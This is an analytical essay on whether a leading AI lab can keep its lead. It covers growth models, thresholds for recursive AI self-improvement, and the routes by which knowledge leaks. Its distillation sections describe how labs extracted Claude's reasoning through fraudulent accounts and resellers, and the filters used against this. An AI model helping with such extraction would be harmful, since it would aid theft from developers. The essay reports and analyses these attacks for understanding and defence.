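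The share of the leader's progress that a follower must match to keep the lag steady depends on how much the leader has sped up during the lag. If the leader now moves twice as fast as it did when it was where the follower is now, the follower needs to match only half of the leader's current progress. It is then moving as fast as the leader did at that point, so the lag stays the same. The table applies this to a six-month lag with exponential progress.

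| Progress doubles every | Leader's level compared with the follower's | Share of the leader's progress that the follower must fail to match if the lag is to last |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 1.01 times | 1.4% |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 29% |
| 6 months | 2 times | 50% |
| 3 months | 4 times | 75% |
| 1 month | 64 times | 98% |

Faster growth makes a six-month lag more valuable but harder to keep. If progress doubled every month, an isolated follower six months behind would be at one sixty-fourth of the leader's level and moving at one sixty-fourth of its speed. It would fail to match 98% of the leader's progress, and the lag would hold. But if 2% of the leader's progress leaked to the follower, on top of the 1.6% it managed alone, the follower would move more than twice as fast. Kokotajlo's 30% share would hold a six-month lag if progress doubled about once a year and everyone else had the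 other 70%. With faster doubling the lag would shrink, and his judgement that 30% is enough would then depend on a shorter lag being decisive.

Growth in compute can shorten a lead without any leak. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreed pause in which the leader stops while a follower, six months behind, secretly carries on. A follower that breaks the agreement on the first day needs 12 months to draw level, partly because a leader that has stopped gives it less and less to copy. One that waits a year before cheating needs 8.61 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.74. The capability gap is the same in each case, but compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so a follower that starts later has more chips to close it with. The figures depend on inputs that Gan assumed, but the direction of the effect requires only that followers' compute keeps growing.

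The strongest consideration in the leader's favor is that leaks take time. Suppose every discovery reaches the followers after six months, roughly the time it takes for staff to change jobs or for rivals to work out what was done. The lag can then never be much longer than six months. But if this delay stays the same while research speeds up, the ratio between the leader and the followers will grow from 1.4 to 64. A reader of Kokotajlo's review made a similar argument, that hoarding becomes easier if the ability to keep secrets stays constant while ideas arrive faster. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shortening of the lag. He concluded that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in past accelerations.

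Another reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo said it might, and called his own model "a bit janky" on this point. He suggested checking whether the number of years of lead a country needs has fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced per year. If only the gap in ideas matters, the leader in the example is slightly better off after the speed-up than before, with 4 units instead of 3.

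### Where the formulas stop working

The hyperbolic formula cannot hold for long, because it reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbola that became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Their curve put the population above 25 billion by 2020, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), while the United Nations estimate for 2024 is about 8.2 billion.

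Hyperbolic growth described world population well for a long time. Under hyperbolic growth, one divided by the population falls in a straight line until it hits zero. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted this quantity and found an approximately straight line from about 1800 to 2000, heading for zero in 2030. After 2000 the data bend away from the line, and he now expects population to peak around 2030.

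Roodman's fit to world output has the same problem. It gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output and puts the chance of no explosion at about 1 in 10^69. A model without an upper limit was bound to produce a number like that, so it is weak evidence about whether a limit exists. Roodman accepts that infinite output is physically impossible. He takes the result to suggest that output may yet grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or that the system may damage something it depends on and collapse. The best evidence against hyperbolic growth, which he also reports, is that output per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7% a year, on average, since 1820. He finds this harder to explain in theory than acceleration. Still, for two centuries the economies at the frontier have behaved much more like the exponential case, in which the leader's proportional advantage stays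 the same.

Physical limits matter to a head start because most of the widening comes at the end. In the hyperbolic example, the ratio of the larger economy to the smaller rises from 2 to 6 in the first 40 years and from 6 to 51 in the next nine. The ratio always equals 1 plus half the size of the larger economy, so that economy must grow 50-fold for the ratio to reach 51. In Forethought's argument, the leader ends up producing more than 99% of world output, which in this example would take more than 98-fold growth.

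Suppose the larger economy reaches a limit at size 10 in year 40. The ratio is then 6, its highest point. The smaller economy keeps growing and reaches 10 in year 90, which ends the head start. Forethought makes the same point about technology. If the leader reaches the limits of what technology can do, others will eventually catch up, so an economic lead is temporary unless the leader uses it to gain a lasting advantage.

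Exponential growth has limits too, and they usually take effect gradually. The nineteenth-century mathematician Pierre François Verhulst proposed the logistic curve, which starts out exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. If a leader and a follower are on the same logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, and the leader is at 50 when the follower is at 20, the leader is 2.5 times as large. When the leader reaches 90, the follower has about 69, and when the leader reaches 99, the follower has about 96. The leader's relative advantage shrinks even though the follower remains just as far behind in time and copies nothing.

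Hanson (2000) avoided infinite growth by describing economic history as a series of exponential stages, each much faster than the one before. He thought it unreasonable to expect the series to be endless. Under this model, a head start would widen only while the leader had entered a new stage and the follower had not. If the leader began doubling every month and the follower did the same six months later, the leader would end up about 64 times larger, and the ratio would then stay there. The size of the lead would depend on how long the follower took to switch, and the leader's secrecy would matter much more in those months than before or after.

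The unit of progress is a weaker point than any of these, at least for AI research. Economists can add up output in dollars, but capability has no natural unit. If a test scores systems from 1 to 1,000, taking the logarithms of the scores may turn a widening gap into a constant or even shrinking one. The calendar lag is the same on both scales, since it depends only on when the leader passed the follower's present level. Lags are therefore easier to compare across tests and years than gaps, although a lag alone does not show how much the leader can do with it.

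## Is AI research feeding on itself inside one lab or across all of them?

When each project's progress speeds up its own research, the leader stays the same amount of time ahead and its proportional advantage grows. AI research could work this way through a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable and more capable systems find better algorithms. But one lab's discoveries may also speed up other labs, whose discoveries then speed up the first, and in that case the loop runs across the whole field. Whether a takeoff would be local depends on how strong the loop is and how much of it runs inside a single lab.

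### A test for progress that speeds itself up

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation organisation METR and eight colleagues set out a test. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little compute it takes to train a model to a given ability, so efficiency doubles when the same ability takes half as much compute. By one measure, the compute needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between then and 2026.

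The test uses an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose algorithms become 1% better while staff and chips stay the same, and new improvements then arrive *E*% faster. The growth rate is new progress divided by the existing level, so it changes by about *E* − 1 per cent. If *E* is above 1, the growth rate rises as algorithms improve, even without more staff or chips. If *E* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if *E* is below 1, the growth rate falls. In Roodman's formula for world output, *E* − 1 is the exponent *B*.

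*E* is the sum of two effects. The first is how past discoveries change the difficulty of finding new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that this effect alone is well below 1, so a steady pace of progress has required ever more researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) reached a similar conclusion about AI algorithms. The second effect comes from AI systems doing research, and its strength is the product of two steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% better algorithms raise a model's ability by 2%, and that each 1% of ability brings 0.4% more discoveries. The AI effect is then 0.8. If past discoveries contribute another 0.5, *E* is 1.3 and progress accelerates.

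Even if AI did all of the research, progress would slow down if ideas became harder to find faster than the AI became better at finding them. By this test, an intelligence explosion might not follow once a machine could design better machines, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

### Fifteen per cent a point

To put numbers on the test, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They rearranged the condition so that three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

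return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They estimated the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed that both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. For the last quantity they used 6.5, because the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assumed that better algorithms help as much as more compute. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must then raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this estimate Anthropic's loop would sustain itself if the newer model made the company's research more than about 15% more productive.

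Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives a rough estimate of 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

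Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' labour is only one input to research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be a gain of 2% to 4% per point over the same range. But the current gain could be higher than the average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been growing. If the whole fourfold increase had come in the last eight points, the current gain would be 19% per point.

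The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of yearly progress in algorithms range from 2.5-fold, for the first and largest stage of training at the biggest scale, to tenfold for the whole process. With the other assumptions unchanged, the threshold would be about 18% at the low estimate and about 7% at the high one. An actual gain of 9% would exceed only the second. But research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but algorithms are not improving faster, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The published figures are too imprecise to show whether the labs are above or below the threshold.

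Even if a lab crossed the research threshold, the acceleration might be limited to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from those that produce economic output, and only the first kind has to feed back for the loop to work. A lab could then approach the research threshold without getting closer to the output threshold.

The acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, total compute would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call a brief acceleration like this a growth spurt.

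### Can a lab run out of experiments?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of the models it released, and the rest for experiments and other training. Suppose AI systems let a lab do ten times as much thinking with the same number of chips. If extra thinking can replace experiments, for example by finding smaller tests that answer the same question, discoveries would come much faster. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, most of the extra thinking would be wasted.

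Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labs can substitute compute and researchers for each other by looking at changes in their relative prices. As chips get cheaper, labs should spend a larger share of their budgets on them if compute can easily replace researchers, and a smaller share if labs need the two in fixed proportions. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. Anson Ho and Whitfill (2025) call for experiments in their essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

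Eth and Davidson, among others, have proposed formulas for how researchers, AI systems and experimental compute combine. Cunningham and colleagues think that nobody understands the returns to intelligence well enough to know the right formula. They would like labs to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure the results. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

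OpenAI's data are also inconclusive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Use of OpenAI's coding agents had grown, but so had the supply of compute, and either could explain the record.

If experiments are the bottleneck, the dominance doctrine's claim that the best AI sets the pace is wrong, because a follower with weaker AI but just as many chips might nearly keep up. Copying would also help more, because a follower that learns which experiment worked can skip the ones that failed.

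The chip shortage might ease if AI made its own training cheaper and faster. Eth and Davidson considered systems that do this repeatedly, so each new model takes less time to train than the last. How far training time can fall matters a great deal.

### How long one round takes

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examined how long the loop takes to go round once, which he calls the generation time. The hyperbolic formula assumes that each gain feeds back instantly. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so growth can't become infinite by then, however large the improvement per round. Growth can become infinite by a given date only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero quickly enough. For example, if the first round took six months, the second three months, the third six weeks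 and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into a year.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short. An AI system might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better training methods take months and a new way of making chips takes decades. He expects the quick loops to run out of gains soon if everything else stays the same. In one path he finds plausible, the growth rate starts at today's human pace, climbs as AI takes over the research, levels off at a much faster exponential, and finally falls as the systems approach a ceiling.

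Self-improvement matters most for a leader, because the same lead in time is a larger advantage when growth is faster. Ord warns that it would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. This warning is strongest if the rival has to go through every round of improvement by itself.

### One lab's loop, or everybody's

Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models labs that pass gains to one another. For a single lab, it uses a reproduction number, much like the number of new cases that each case of a disease causes. This number is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing and reaches the next model, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify when the number is above 1. In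 one scenario, the boost starts at 3, half of it survives and the difficulty rate is 2, which gives 0.75, so each improvement leads to a smaller one and the effect dies away.

In the simplest version of the model, adding staff or chips makes a lab faster without changing this number. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that a lab has entered the amplifying regime, and a lab that has just entered it may look the same as before.

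For several labs, Burtsev arranges the numbers in a grid, or matrix. It holds each lab's internal gain and the transfer it receives from each of the others. The network takes off when the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which improvements eventually multiply in each round, is above 1. For two labs with internal gains *a* and *d* and transfers *b* and *c*, it is:

*λ* = (*a* + *d*) / 2 + √(((*a* − *d*) / 2)² + *b* × *c*)

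If two equal labs each have an internal gain of 0.7 and a transfer of 0.4 from the other, the formula gives 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. The pair takes off, although neither lab could alone. If a leader has an internal gain of 1.2, its rival has 0.5, and the transfers between them are only 0.05, the formula gives 1.204, so the rival adds almost nothing to the leader's own 1.2. The table follows one discovery, worth 1 unit, that the first lab in each pair makes.

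| Round | Equal labs: discoverer | Equal labs: other lab | Unequal labs: leader | Unequal labs: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.44 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 2.51 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 6.35 | 0.45 |

With equal labs, the discoverer's advantage nearly disappears after five rounds, while the total keeps growing by 10% a round. With unequal labs, the rival's gains eventually grow as fast as the leader's, by about 20% a round, but settle at 7% of the leader's size. If the rival received a transfer of 0.4 and gave nothing back, the network's eigenvalue would still be 1.2, but the rival's gains would settle at 57% of the leader's. The eigenvalue therefore indicates whether a takeoff happens, but how local it is depends on how the gains are split between the labs.

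In this model, if one of the two equal labs stops sharing its work but keeps reading the other's, the product *b* × *c* is zero and the number drops to 0.7, which stops the takeoff for both. With three such labs, the number is 1.5 while all of them share. If one stops sharing, the other two keep a loop going between them at 1.1. Everyone slows down, but the gains of the lab that stopped settle at twice the size of the others'. This is close to the strategy of "private advantages" that Yudkowsky described, and it depends on the other two labs continuing to share.

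A number slightly above 1 also gives followers time to respond. Burtsev shows that the time an improvement takes to lead to better research limits the speed of amplification, however fast a lab works in the meantime. With his usual delay of six months, gains in a lab with a number of 1.2 could grow by at most 44% a year and would take nearly two years to double. The number also falls as a line of research runs out, so a takeoff can end on its own, with the lab keeping whatever it gained.

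Burtsev compares three closed labs, the strongest with an internal gain of exactly 1, with three open labs that all have gains below 1 but share heavily. In his model, the open labs take 2.8 years to go from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it, despite putting in 20% less effort, while the closed labs take 6.1 years. This result comes from the gains and transfers he chose, and he says his parameters are illustrative, so it is not evidence that real openness would be faster.

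No one has measured these gains for real labs, but the history of algorithms provides one indirect clue. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes algorithmic progress largely to many incremental changes that add up, with few breakthroughs like the transformer. Hanson expected progress of that kind. It favours high transfers because a lab that collects small improvements from everywhere has more to combine than one that relies on its own, provided that the improvements get out through publications, staff or copying. However, this evidence comes from research by people, and Genewein and colleagues say that the point at which frictions will slow AI-led research is unknown.

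### What the labs report about themselves

The leading labs have begun to publish figures on what AI contributes to their research. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic (2026) reported that engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They also reported that Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers half of the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The comparison of research decisions is better evidence of whether AI research is feeding on itself, because a lab can merge eight times as much code without finding eight times as many improvements.

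Help Net Security reported in September that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, while in June the agents' total effort was still below the staff's. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was running more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. The agents seldom did high-level planning. Agent-workdays measure how long the agents worked, but Cunningham's test depends on how much faster the next improvement came.

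The latest claim came with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released to the public with that rating, according to passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi. GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out with it, did not reach the threshold. OpenAI used five tests:

- finding out why past research experiments had failed;
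- writing a small program that runs faster on an OpenAI chip;
- cutting the time needed to train a small language model;
- improving an already trained model on a fixed budget;
- building models for machine-learning competitions.

All five tests have answers that can be checked by computer or against a known solution, and Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up this kind of work first. None requires the model to decide what is worth researching. The rating is therefore better evidence of narrow ability than of whether OpenAI's research as a whole has accelerated. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are too few to give a full picture but good enough when combined with experience from internal use, and he was struck by a very large jump on the language-model training test.

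He also reports that Epoch's index put GPT-6.2 Astra about level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, after a period in which Anthropic trailed. If one lab had a strong loop and the other did not, a gap should have started to open. But two private loops of similar strength would produce the same result as heavy exchange between the labs, and the comparison leaves out any models that either company has not released.

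## How do ideas, staff and model skills leave a leading lab?

Exchange between labs can keep them level only if knowledge leaves each lab fast enough. It can leave through publications, staff, products, suppliers and theft, and each route carries a different kind of knowledge. Economists have measured some of these routes in other industries, and their results give a baseline for AI labs.

### How fast secrets leaked before AI

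In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how soon information reached their rivals. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months, so they would know about a three-year project by roughly its halfway point. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

Using an idea takes longer than hearing about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later study, traced ideas through the American economy using citations between papers. The most frequent lag was 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology in the same firms. Ideas took about three years to pass between universities, or between universities and firms. Citations come late because a firm first has to work with the idea and write up the results. The two studies are compatible if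 rivals needed about a year to learn of an idea and a few more to build on it.

Patents did little to slow the spread of ideas in most industries. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed research executives, who generally rated a head start, and the experience that comes with it, as better protection for a new product than a patent. Using data on American firms from 1981 to 2001, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) compared how much other firms gain from the knowledge a firm's research produces with how much they lose when it takes their customers. They found that the gain was larger, and estimated the return on research at about 55% for society as a whole and 21% for the firm that paid for it.

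Using outside knowledge also saves time, at least for firms that are good at it. Mansfield, in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, found that Japanese firms tended to develop new products and processes faster and more cheaply than American ones, but seemingly only when the innovation drew on technology from outside the firm.

A year's delay matters much more in AI than in the industries Mansfield surveyed, because AI progresses faster. Most of the channels out of an AI lab take less than a year, though they don't all carry the same things.

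### Publications and announcements

A paper can pass on a whole method, while a product announcement passes on much less. But rivals can still learn from an announcement that an approach works, and stop using chips on the alternatives. Forethought gives the example of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. The announcement included a graph of how performance rose with the compute used for each answer. Forethought thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

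The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to extract reasoning abilities from American models, and used what it extracted to train R1. The case therefore can't show how much the announcement alone helped DeepSeek.

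A lab can slow the spread of its ideas by revealing less. OpenAI, for example, showed o1's users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Labs have a harder time hiding what a model can do, since any customer can test it and labs want customers, investors and recruits to know. Rivals learn what is possible on the day the model goes on sale, even if they have to work out the method themselves.

### Staff who change employer

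Staff know things that labs don't publish, such as which experiments failed and which settings need care. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains why this kind of knowledge moves between competitors. An engineer whose firm lacks some know-how usually can't find it in print, because it is too specialised. The engineer has to develop it, which may be slow and expensive, or ask another specialist, and the people most likely to know often work for firms with similar products. The know-how may therefore spread through a conversation, without anyone changing jobs.

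AI researchers move between leading labs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta recruited a group of OpenAI researchers for its new superintelligence lab and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, the lab's chief scientist. The law makes such moves easy in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. Since 1872 the state has refused to enforce most contracts that stop a worker from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave one lab and start at a rival within days. Since 2024 it has applied this rule regardless of where the worker signed the contract. English courts, by contrast, will enforce such a clause if they think it reasonable, so a lab with staff in London may be able to stop a departing researcher from joining a rival for some months.

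Trade-secret law still applies in California. A departing researcher may not take documents or code, but a court can't easily separate a former employer's secrets from a person's general skill. Labs can also offer shares that staff lose if they leave early, or divide a project so that few people understand all of it. A recruit's knowledge also goes out of date. If a researcher spends two months negotiating and another two learning the new lab's systems, their ideas are four months old by the time they are useful.

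It is hard to measure how much these moves speed up the hiring lab. Meta, for example, was also spending heavily on chips when it hired from OpenAI, so its later progress can't be credited to the recruits alone.

### Distillation from a model on sale

In the simplest form of distillation, the copying lab sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the stronger model also writes out its reasoning, the copying lab can train on that, which is usually more valuable. It can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts, then train towards higher grades. Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

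This channel transfers skill at the tasks in the questions, but not the original model's parameters, its training methods or the research behind them. A follower can end up with a model that writes code nearly as well as the leader's without knowing how the leader would build its next model.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Anthropic added more cases in September, including a much larger one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The table gives Anthropic's own counts, in which an exchange is one request and its reply.

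| Lab | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for training its own model |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July 2026 | Skills to improve its Qwen models |

Alibaba's total is about nine times that of the other three combined. Its traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had begun passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude and training on its replies. Those conversations would look much more like ordinary use than a stream of test questions would.

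The best evidence of how soon copying can start comes from MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The follower then needs time to collect answers and train on them, and it is further behind by however many months the leader used the model privately before selling it.

How much this copying contributed to the followers' progress is much less certain. Anthropic attributes the rapid advances of these labs "in significant part" to abilities they took from American models, and the American agencies call distillation the core of Chinese firms' strategy. China rejects the allegations, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Anthropic also has an interest in its explanation, because the company supports American limits on chip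 exports, and the success of Chinese labs would otherwise suggest that the limits don't work. Its evidence of copying is fairly strong, since some request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, for example. But counting exchanges doesn't show how good the copying labs' models would have been without them.

American labs use other companies' models too. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. If so, skills extracted from Claude may have reached Thinking Machines through Kimi.

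### How well the defences work

MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* summarises three defences that the American agencies recommended to AI companies in September. The agencies advised companies to get better at spotting unusual patterns of use, share what they find with one another and with cloud providers, and subtly alter their models' replies to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. The last measure may not work for long, since the agencies also reported that distillers check the data they collect for such tampering.

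A month later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence suggesting that its new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company restricts the movement of Claude's reasoning between accounts, uses an automated two-stage filter to block attempts to extract that reasoning, and bans or limits persistent offenders, whom it also charges for blocked requests. Anthropic puts the filter's false-alarm rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also reported strengthening its protections, in a passage that thezvi quotes.

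Anthropic made this estimate itself and can count only the extraction it detects. Even if the figure is right, what remains may still be useful. Between 1% and 10% of Alibaba's peak traffic would be 30,000 to 300,000 exchanges a day, enough to match DeepSeek's whole reported total in half a day to five days. This comparison is rough because the reduction refers to reasoning text, while the campaign totals count exchanges, which vary in length.

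Distillers can also get around a lab's filters by buying logs of other people's conversations with its models. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers have been doing this with American models. Those conversations came from legitimate accounts, so the lab had no reason to block them.

Defence also costs the lab sales. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens, the word fragments AI companies count to measure use. The surest defence would be to stop selling the model, which would cost far more.

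### Suppliers and cloud hosts

Leading labs share many suppliers, so a better chip that a manufacturer designs with one lab's needs in mind may soon be on sale to the others. A firm that prepares training data for several labs can also see which skills each is trying to teach its models. Labs evidently take this risk seriously. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepared data for several labs, and Google and OpenAI then moved to wind down their work with it.

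Cloud companies also resell the labs' models, so a distiller banned by one seller can try another. The agencies reported that Chinese companies sent requests through cloud providers, and through resellers that automatically hide who is asking, and switched routes automatically when one failed. A lab acting alone sees only part of such a campaign. Contracts and shared warnings may slow distillation by this route, but a lab would need its own data centres and chips to stop it entirely.

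### Theft

A model's parameters are a file, and anyone who steals a copy gets all of the model's skills at once. Distillation gives a follower only the skills it thought to ask about, and each person hired away brings only part of the lab's knowledge. The thief can use the stolen model as soon as they have enough chips to run it. Soviet spies, by comparison, could pass on the design of the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build the industrial plant to make one.

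Someone who steals only a model's parameters could run and adjust the model but might struggle to build its successor, because the parameters don't show how the lab trained it. A thief who also took the lab's research code would be much better placed to build one. Labs can slow theft by limiting who can access the files and how much data can leave the building at once. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these limits work, because the most successful thefts go unnoticed.

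### Taking products apart

Anyone who buys a physical product can study its design. Forethought thinks it unrealistic to stop another country from getting a few chips, phones or robots and taking them apart. The executives Levin and colleagues surveyed presumably knew that products could be copied this way when they said they preferred a head start to a patent.

Taking a product apart shows what it is made of and often how it works, but less about how to make it cheaply and in large numbers. A rival that has mapped every layer of an advanced chip still needs machines that can print those layers, and few companies make them. Copying products this way is therefore slower than distillation. It matters more for the output threshold than for the research threshold, because AI-designed batteries and robots would have to leave the lab before they could earn much.

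### Would automated labs leak less?

Several of these channels depend on people. Bostrom remarks that an AI has no employees who might resign in anger, and a similar point would apply to a lab where AI systems did nearly all the research. Only a handful of people might understand the latest methods, and the AI workers would not change jobs, talk to friends at other firms or take bribes.

A secret is much less likely to leave with a departing employee if few people know it. Suppose each person who knows it has a 15% chance of moving to a rival in any year. If 100 people know it, the chance that at least one moves within a month is about 74%. If only five know it, the chance is under 7%. Over a full year, the chance for those five rises to 56%, but a year would be a very long time in a lab whose research had sped up greatly.

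One reply is that an automated lab's whole research staff could be stolen as files. A thief who takes documents from a lab staffed by people still lacks the researchers. In an automated lab, the model parameters and the software around them are the researchers, so one successful theft would cut the calendar lag to almost nothing. A thief with as many chips as the leader could then improve its copy at the same rate. Automation might therefore make leaks rarer but far more damaging, and the net effect depends on how well a lab can guard a few files.

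The leader also has to sell something to cross the output threshold. Distillation grew enormously during 2026 without help from the labs' staff, so replacing those staff would not stop it. Forethought adds that cognitive labour is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are outside any one country. American AI systems might instruct workers in German factories on how to build new kinds of robot, which German engineers could then examine. Forethought also considers whether the AI systems could refuse to help anyone copy the technology. A single seller might enforce such a rule, but two equally capable sellers would find it harder, because each would profit from helping customers copy goods that the other's AI had designed.

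Followers will also have AI to take products apart and work out how they were made. If inventing becomes 100 times faster, copying could speed up as much, and the copier starts with more clues than the inventor had. This argument is good when the follower's AI is nearly as able as the leader's, but it weakens quickly as the gap grows.

Suppose copying a discovery takes a tenth of the effort of making it. A follower whose AI works at a quarter of the leader's speed can copy 2.5 discoveries for every one the leader makes, so it keeps up easily. At one sixty-fourth of the leader's speed, it can copy about one in six. The follower can keep pace only while the leader is less than ten times as fast, a lead of about 3.3 doublings. That lead is about ten months if AI speed doubles every three months, and a little over three months if it doubles every month.

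The tenth is an invented figure, and copying may cost far less for software than for a robot, but any fixed figure gives the same pattern. Reverse engineering would limit a small lead but do little against a large one, and faster research makes a lead large in fewer months. Reverse engineering also doesn't help a follower with discoveries that the leader uses only inside its own lab, since there is no product to take apart.

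## How far behind are the fast followers?

Outsiders can't see ideas move between labs, but they can measure how long followers take to match the leader's results. Most measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Open-weight models are a convenient stand-in for followers because most of their makers, many of them Chinese, have far less compute than the leading American labs. The stand-in is imperfect because some followers keep their strongest models closed, as Alibaba often does.

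### The lag in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

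For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. This rule is generous, since an open model that scores lower than an older closed model in 90% of the resamples still counts as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag rose to six months. Six months fits the 8-point gap in scores better. The best closed models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

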